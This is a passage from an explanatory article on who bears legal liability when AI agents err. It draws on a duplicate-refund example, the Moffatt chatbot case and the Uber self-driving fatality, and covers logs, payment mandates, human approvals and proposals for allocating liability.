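| Defective model repeated the refund | Up to $3,600 | At least $400 |

The contract's wording could change any of these results. The shop might negotiate an indemnity (a promise by the supplier to cover certain losses) or insure the losses it would still have to bear. It should check that the policy covers an agent's mistakes, because an insurer may argue that a payment the shop's own system made correctly on request is not a theft or a breakdown.

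A liability cap in the shop's contract with its supplier doesn't bind customers or regulators, as Frankfurt Kurnit notes. If the agent mistakenly disclosed a customer's address and she was awarded $50,000, the shop would have to pay her in full and might recover only $2,400 from the supplier. That could leave a small shop with a $47,600 loss, which is a bigger danger than the refunds.

### Logs, mandates and approvals as evidence

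The outcome of the $4,000 dispute depends on facts that only records can establish, such as whether the limit was switched on and what the employee saw. Records mattered a great deal even in a small case like *Moffatt*. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract but didn't produce them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that this evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted the figure of about $380 a flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

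A company that runs an agent can expect similar treatment. A log that records each policy decision could prove that the supplier's software ignored the limit. Without one, the shop has only its own word that it set a limit. The supplier often holds the log, so the shop needs a contractual right to see it. If the shop normally deletes logs after 30 days, it should stop once it expects a dispute, because courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence.

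A payment mandate, which records what a person authorised an agent to spend, helps settle whether it had authority to make a payment. If a shop's mandate allows one refund of up to $400 and the agent pays ten, the other nine are clearly outside the agent's actual authority. But the mandate can't prove that the customer was entitled to the first refund, or that a person who signed a broad mandate understood it.

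Records can also harm the company that keeps them. After OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June, the company could no longer say that it had no warning. Where liability depends on what a company knew, a company worried about negligence claims may be tempted not to monitor its agents too closely. That would be dangerous, since a court may decide that failing to monitor was itself negligent.

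### The person who clicked "approve"

An approval record may mean that a person considered an agent's action and accepted it, or that she clicked on her 200th prompt of the day without reading it. To tell which, a court would need to know what the prompt showed, how long she had it open, how many others she handled that day and whether she had the authority to refuse.

Companies have an incentive to keep human approvals even when those approvals catch few problems. Frankfurt Kurnit expects suppliers to protect themselves by requiring human oversight in their contracts. A supplier could then answer the shop's claim by pointing to the employee's click, even though the supplier designed the approval prompt and knew that people approve nearly everything.

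The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

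Employers usually pay outsiders for mistakes their employees make at work, so the shop's employee is more likely to lose her job than to owe anyone $3,200. The shop should give her the facts and enough time to decide, and record both, so that she is treated fairly and her approval is useful as evidence.

### Who should be liable?

Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that courts will ask which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm. The main proposals for allocating liability differ on who that is, and each gives someone a different reason to monitor the agent.

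**Deployers.** The shop knows its refund policy, sets the limits and sees the bank statement, so it can catch a duplicate refund more easily than anyone else. If it always pays for the agent's mistakes, it has a strong reason to cap refunds and read its logs. But it can't inspect the model, and a small company may be unable to pay for serious harm. Suppliers would also have less reason to fix a fault when the losses fall on thousands of small customers, unless those customers can find out about it and switch.

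**Providers.** A provider that fixes a fault in its model fixes it for every customer, and it can build monitors that no shop could. Making providers liable would encourage them to find faults before their customers do. But a provider doesn't know whether a shop's customer deserves a refund. If liable, it might restrict what agents can do or read more of its customers' data, and the shop would have less reason to check its own accounts. *Mobley* puts some pressure on suppliers without removing it from employers, which seems better than putting it all on one of them.

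**Strict liability with insurance.** Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took reasonable care. Because it pays either way, it gains nothing by staying ignorant of what the agent does, and it has much less reason to worry about creating damaging records. Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims receive the money, and insurers could require logs or charge more to companies that don't limit their agents' spending.

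Insurance for agents is hard to price because nobody has measured how often they cause harm or how much. If every company pays the same premium, careful companies subsidise careless ones, and insurance gives neither much reason to monitor their agents. Strict liability could also discourage useful agents that rarely cause harm. It is easiest to justify for physical injury, where losses can be severe and victims usually have no control over the agent. The EU directive already comes close to imposing it for such injuries.

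**Existing law.** Contract, negligence, agency and discrimination law already apply to companies that use agents, and courts can adapt them case by case without legislators having to predict the technology. This is broadly Baker McKenzie's view. A company that could be sued under any of these laws has a reason to monitor its agents, but it can't be sure what monitoring a court will consider reasonable.

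Courts are also slow. Mobley sued in 2023, and more than three years later no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Small losses may never reach a court. Moffatt pursued a claim for C$880 through months of emails and a tribunal, but few people would do that to recover an $8 delivery charge. If an agent wrongly refused to refund that charge to 10,000 customers, the shop would keep $80,000, and the law would give it little reason to look for the mistake unless the customers could sue together or a regulator intervened.
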